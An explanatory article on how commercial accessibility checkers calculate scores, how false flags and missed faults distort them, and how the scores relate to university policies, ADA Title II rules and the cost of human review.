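ObservePoint, a company that audits websites, counts every item that a rule checks. Gircoveanu, in *How Accessibility Scoring Works*, gives its formula:

score = 100 × (1 − actual penalties ÷ maximum possible penalties)

Each failure adds a penalty of 1, 3, 5 or 8, depending on whether the problem is minor, moderate, serious or critical. A form field with no label is a critical problem. If 20 of a page's 100 form fields have no label, the penalties total 8 × 20 = 160 out of a possible 8 × 100 = 800, so the score is 80.

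BrowserStack counts rules. BrowserStack's *Accessibility Score calculation* covers websites, and *Accessibility score calculation*, its counterpart for phone apps, uses the same basic formula:

score = 100 × P ÷ (P + F)

The score is P ÷ (P + F). Each rule that passes adds 1, 3, 7 or 10 to P, depending on its severity, and each rule that fails adds twice as much to F. One failing item fails the whole rule. If nine serious rules pass and one fails, P is 9 × 7 = 63, F is 2 × 7 = 14, and the score is 63 ÷ 77, or 82%.

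Lighthouse, Google's tool for testing web pages, also fails a whole rule when one item fails, but it doesn't double the penalty. According to Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score*, the score is a weighted average in which the rule for missing image descriptions has a weight of 10 and the rule for poor text contrast has 7. If a page were scored on ten rules of equal weight and failed one, it would get 90%.

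To compare the three methods, suppose a page has 200 images and no real faults. Ten serious rules of equal weight each test 20 of the images. The table shows how different numbers of false flags would change the score.

| False flags | Items counted (ObservePoint) | Rules counted (Lighthouse) | Rules counted, failures doubled (BrowserStack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 99.5 | 90 | 82 |
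| Ten, all under one rule | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| Ten, one under each rule | 95 | 0 | 0 |

One false flag lowers a score that counts items by half a point, and lowers the score under BrowserStack's formula by 18 points. With a score that counts rules, further false flags under the same rule do not lower the score, but one false flag under each of the other rules brings it down to zero.

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of images and its errors are independent, a rule that tests 20 images has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is still 18%.

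A false finding can also hide progress. Suppose a rule has one real failure and one false one. Fixing the real failure leaves a rule-based score unchanged, because the false finding still fails the rule. An instructor or developer watching the score would conclude that the repair had achieved nothing.

BrowserStack used to base its accessibility score on a count of items, but now counts rules. In a post about the change, it says some sites had scored highly by passing many small checks while critical problems remained. If a page passes 1,999 of 2,000 equally weighted checks, it scores 99.95% even if the one failure is an unlabelled button that stops a blind person from submitting a form. Counting rules makes that barrier visible in the score, but a misread arrow lowers the score just as much if its rule has the same severity.

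The effect of a false failure also depends on the severity of the failed rule. With nine serious rules passing, one false failure lowers a BrowserStack score to 97% if the failed rule is minor, 82% if it is serious and 76% if it is critical. The weights reflect the makers' judgment of how much a problem affects users. Cypress points out that WCAG doesn't rank its criteria by severity.

### Errors that raise a score

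Missing a real fault raises the score. In the example with ten serious rules, a real contrast failure would give a BrowserStack score of 82%. If the detector doesn't find the text, the contrast rule has nothing to test and drops out of the calculation. The other nine rules pass, and the score is 100%.

Detecting text where there is none can even raise a page's score. Suppose a page passes eight serious rules and fails two, for a score of 56 ÷ 70, or 80%. The checker then mistakes a dark arrow for text and applies the contrast rule, which the arrow passes. The page now has nine passes, and its score rises to 82% although nothing about it has improved.

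### Pages, files and courses

To score a whole website, BrowserStack adds up the weights from all the pages before dividing. If a site has ten pages with ten serious rules each, a false flag on one page gives a score of 693 ÷ 707, or 98%. If the flag is on a logo in the footer of every page, the misreading counts as ten failures and the score is 82%.

The app score treats a whole report as a single unit, so a false flag on one screen fails the rule for the entire report and gives a score of 82%, however many screens passed. BrowserStack's rule on images with text applies to apps, so its false flags can have this effect.

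Marker.io, another company that monitors websites, weights problems by severity and how often they recur. *Understanding your accessibility score and checks* notes that a site's score can be lower than the score of every page on it. This happens because a repeated problem, such as a misread logo in a shared footer, counts for more across the site.

Course software often scores individual files before whole courses. Accessibility+, a checker sold by the education software company D2L, gives each issue 1 to 4 points by severity and calculates a score for each file. It combines the file scores with equal weight into a course score, then averages the courses the same way. In D2L's example, two courses scoring 35.4% and 54.0% average 44.7%.

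D2L doesn't explain exactly how issues become a file's score, so the file scores in this example are invented. If a false contrast flag lowers one image's score from 100% to 40% and every other file scores 100%, the course score falls to 98.5% in a course with 40 files and to 85% in a course with four.

An average that weights every file equally can hide problems more than it exaggerates them. A course with 90 small photographs that score 100% and ten required documents that score zero averages 90%. D2L labels that score "Good / Excellent", even though some students may be unable to read any of the required documents.

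Ally takes a weighted average of its checks, according to Lansing Community College's *Accessibility Indicators and Scores*. Anthology's *Accessibility Scores* sorts the results into four bands: low (0–33%), medium (34–66%), high (67–99%) and perfect (100%). It doesn't list the weights, so readers can't use it to calculate how far one false flag lowers a score.

The effect of a false finding also depends on how close the score is to the edge of a band. A fall from 90% to 80% leaves a file in Ally's "high" band, but a fall from 67% to 66% moves it down to "medium". Lansing expects every file to have at least a green indicator, so an instructor could end up looking for a fault that doesn't exist because of a small error near that boundary.

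Products also label the same score differently. A score of 70% is "high" in Ally, "needs improvement" in D2L and Marker.io, and "fair" in ObservePoint, which recommends a plan for significant work. Two colleges that require a "good" score may therefore be setting different standards, even if their checkers calculate scores the same way.

### Half a million flags at the University of Washington

A working group at the University of Washington (2025) reported how many image issues Ally found in course pages and files over two terms.

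| Term | Severe | Major | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 40 | 249,594 | 0 | 249,634 |
| Spring 2024 | 67 | 239,021 | 0 | 239,088 |
| Both | 107 | 488,615 | 0 | 488,722 |

These are counts of issues, not images, and one file can have several issues. The report doesn't separate the two kinds of major issue, missing descriptions and poor contrast.

The "minor" column is zero, and Ally rates text missing from an image's description as a minor issue, so none of the 488,722 issues came from the check for missing text. Either Ally found no such problems in hundreds of thousands of results, which seems unlikely, or the university's data didn't include them. Any misreadings in the total would have to come from the contrast check or the seizure check.

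The group didn't count how many flags were false. Software can easily detect a missing description, though the flag is unhelpful if the image is decorative. Contrast flags are more doubtful, for the reasons in the previous section. Without knowing how many of the major issues are of each kind, we can't tell whether false flags number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

University staff could estimate the share of contrast flags that are false to within about 5 percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 by hand. They could check a separate sample of images flagged for missing descriptions to estimate how many are decorative.

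The report also says that deleting unused files from a course may raise its Ally score, even if nothing is repaired. This could be a useful cleanup, but the higher score doesn't mean that the material students use has become more accessible.

### Accepting 95% at Austin Community College

Austin Community College's benchmark is 100%, but it also accepts a course that scores between 95% and 99% if all the remaining flags are of types on the college's list. Such a course needs no further action.

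Besides low contrast in decoration, the list includes decorative images without descriptions and scans of historical documents that students analyse as objects. It also includes flags that persist after a repair, which can happen when an instructor replaces a faulty file but the old version stays in the course's storage, where Ally keeps scanning it. The college tells instructors to delete the stored copy and ask for technical help if the flag remains.

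Some problems need fixing whatever the score, such as required videos without captions and images that contain teaching data but have no description. Checking for these problems is a better test than a percentage alone, because a course at 99% could still contain an exam that a blind student can't read.

The list covers only what Ally has flagged, which is a weakness of the policy. A course with a serious barrier that Ally missed could score 100% and get less scrutiny than one at 96% with four harmless flags.

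The lower limit of 95% doesn't separate harmless flags from harmful ones either. A course with no real barriers could score 90% if it had enough false findings. The college doesn't treat that score as a violation, because it describes Ally's scores as automated indicators, not legal determinations.

### What a score means in law

In the United States, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to state and local governments, including public colleges and universities. A rule from 2024 requires their websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA. Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved both of the rule's deadlines back by about a year. eCFR's *Requirements for web and mobile accessibility* gives the current ones:

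- **April 26, 2027** for public bodies with a population of 50,000 or more.
- **April 26, 2028** for smaller ones and for special district governments.

*Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Market Business News, November 2026) gives the same dates. The dates could still change, since the National Federation of the Blind has sued over the delay, according to *Most States Progress on Website Accessibility, But Gaps Remain* (Farmington Voice, 2026).

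The Department of Justice's 2024 rule sets no passing score. While drafting it, the department considered requiring a minimum percentage of conformance, either simple or weighted. Some of the weighted versions counted severe barriers more heavily, as ObservePoint and BrowserStack do. The department rejected them all because a single error can stop someone from applying for public benefits, even if it affects only a small part of the site. It also found no good reason to choose any particular percentage or formula.

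Under the rule, a public body that falls short of WCAG still complies if it can show that the failure would not affect disabled people's ability to use the site or app with substantially equivalent timeliness, privacy, independence and ease of use. The Department of Justice expects this exception to apply only rarely. It gives the example of a WCAG 2.1 criterion on code structure that browser improvements have made unnecessary. A body can also argue that compliance would fundamentally alter a service or impose an undue burden.

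If a checker misreads an arrow as text and reports poor contrast, but the arrow meets the rule for graphics, there is no violation and the public body doesn't need the exception. It may still have to spend time showing this. People who commented on the draft rule feared many legal claims over trivial errors, and the department agreed that automated testing lets anyone find evidence of a technical failure without having encountered a barrier. Such testing would also produce false findings.

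High scores have no special legal standing either. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against accessiBe, which had claimed that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. The FTC alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and that accessiBe had made paid reviews look independent. According to the FTC, the final order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming that its automated products can make or keep any site compliant unless it has evidence.

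The case concerned a product marketed as repairing websites, not scoring them, and the order binds only accessiBe. But a company that advertised a score of 100% as proof of compliance would face a similar problem, because the score covers only what its software can test. Marker.io's guide and Cypress both warn that their scores don't guarantee full compliance.

### What to do with doubtful results

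If a checker can't determine whether a pattern is text, it can flag the pattern for a person to review. Checker developers disagree about how a flagged pattern should affect the score before that review.

BrowserStack's app checker counts an item that needs a manual check as a pass until someone confirms the violation. Marker.io and Cypress leave such items out of the score. The University of Illinois' checker, according to the university's *Concepts and Terms*, divides the number of passes by the total of passes, failures and items that need a manual check, so doubtful items lower the score.

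Suppose a checker tests 100 items. It passes 80, fails 5 and leaves 15 undecided. A person later finds that 10 of the 15 are real failures and 5 are fine, so the correct score is 85%. The table applies each approach to a count of items, ignoring severity.

| Treatment of the 15 doubtful items | Calculation | Score before review |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 95 ÷ 100 | 95% |
| Leave them out | 80 ÷ 85 | 94% |
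| Count them in the total but not as passes | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |

The first two treatments both protect the score from false flags, but they also remove a reason to review the items. Under the first, an organisation that confirms the ten real failures lowers its score from 95% to 85%, while one that never reviews the items keeps its 95%. The Illinois method encourages review, because clearing an item can raise the score but never lower it. However, a site with many harmless but doubtful images scores badly until someone examines them. Publishing the number of unreviewed items beside the score would make it easier to interpret under either approach.

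Most of these products also let people dismiss findings. In Marker.io, the score updates as soon as someone ignores an issue, so a developer can quickly correct for a false finding, but ignoring a real one changes the score in the same way. Cypress recommends reaching 100% by fixing some problems and ignoring the ones the team has decided not to fix. A score reached that way is useful for noticing new faults but is a poor measure of the barriers that remain.

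### Fewer false flags, more missed barriers

Another remedy is to report only what the software can establish with near certainty, as the fixed rules in GitHub's alt-text plugin do. The rule for generic words, for example, requires an exact match, so it flags "image" but not "image of the login screen with the SSO button highlighted". The developers accepted that these rules miss a lot of bad alt text.

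Even a literal rule can be wrong about what users experience. GitHub's first test for repeated descriptions compared images that were next to each other in the page's code, so it flagged header and footer logos that were far apart on screen. The developers now compare the gap between the images with their size. An exact-match rule also can't replace a text detector, because a list of words can't show whether a photograph contains writing.

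Raising the detector's confidence threshold is simpler. In the opening example, suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% and recall from 95% to 80%. The detector then raises about 10 false flags instead of 48, but misses eight images with text instead of two. That may be worthwhile for a busy web team that would otherwise ignore all the flags, but not if the eight missed images include the only notice of an exam date.

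Repeated scans allow a finer adjustment when results vary between scans. In the previous section's example, a detector finds text in 80% of scans and misreads an arrow in 10%. A checker that scans three times could require two or three detections before reporting a finding, instead of just one.

| Report an item if the detector finds it in | Chance of reporting the real text | Chance of reporting the arrow |
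|---|---|---|
| At least one of three scans | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of three scans | 90% | 3% |
| All three scans | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two detections in three scans removes most of the false reports and loses fewer real ones than requiring three. It also finds more of the real text than a single scan does. But the calculation assumes that the scans are independent. If the software always gives the same answer for the same pixels, the second and third scans will only repeat the first one's mistakes.

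AI-based checkers, by contrast, mostly find more barriers but also raise more false flags. The figures in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* imply that for every 100 real problems, axe would find 36 and raise about four false flags, while the AI tool would find 86 and raise about 68. The extra 50 problems are a large gain if someone has time to sort through the results. If the findings go straight into a score, the score will include the false flags too.

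An AI checker's instructions affect both how many problems it finds and how many false flags it raises. When the researchers listed the WCAG criteria for Claude Code, a general programming agent, the share of problems it found rose from 60% to 77%, but it also raised more false flags. Most false findings by the AI checkers in the InterA11y test came from incomplete evidence or misinterpreting the evidence or the rules. Giving these checkers more information about a page could therefore reduce their errors without making them more cautious, though the figures don't show by how much.

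### The cost of human review

A person can usually tell at a glance whether a photograph contains writing, and human review is the only remedy here that can also determine what the writing is for. But it takes a lot of work. At two minutes each, reviewing the 86 flags from the opening example would take about three hours, and reviewing all 1,000 images would take 33 hours.

At the University of Washington, spending one minute on each of the 488,722 issues would take more than 8,100 hours, or about four years for one full-time employee. The working group found that many instructors felt they lacked the time or skill to deal with the flags. Farmington Voice reports that in a survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, 69% of states said they lacked the staff or resources to address every accessibility issue on their sites and apps. When the Department of Justice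 postponed the deadlines in April 2026, one reason it gave was that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale, so much of the work remained manual.

Reviewers can save time by starting with flags that affect required material or appear on many pages. They need to judge a repeated logo only once if the checker can apply their decision to every copy. Checking a random sample of the remaining flags would show whether a rule is reliable enough to keep in the score.

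Reviewing flags still doesn't find what the detector missed. In the opening example, two images with text are among the 914 that received no flag. Someone who checked 100 of those at random would have only about a 21% chance of finding at least one of the two.
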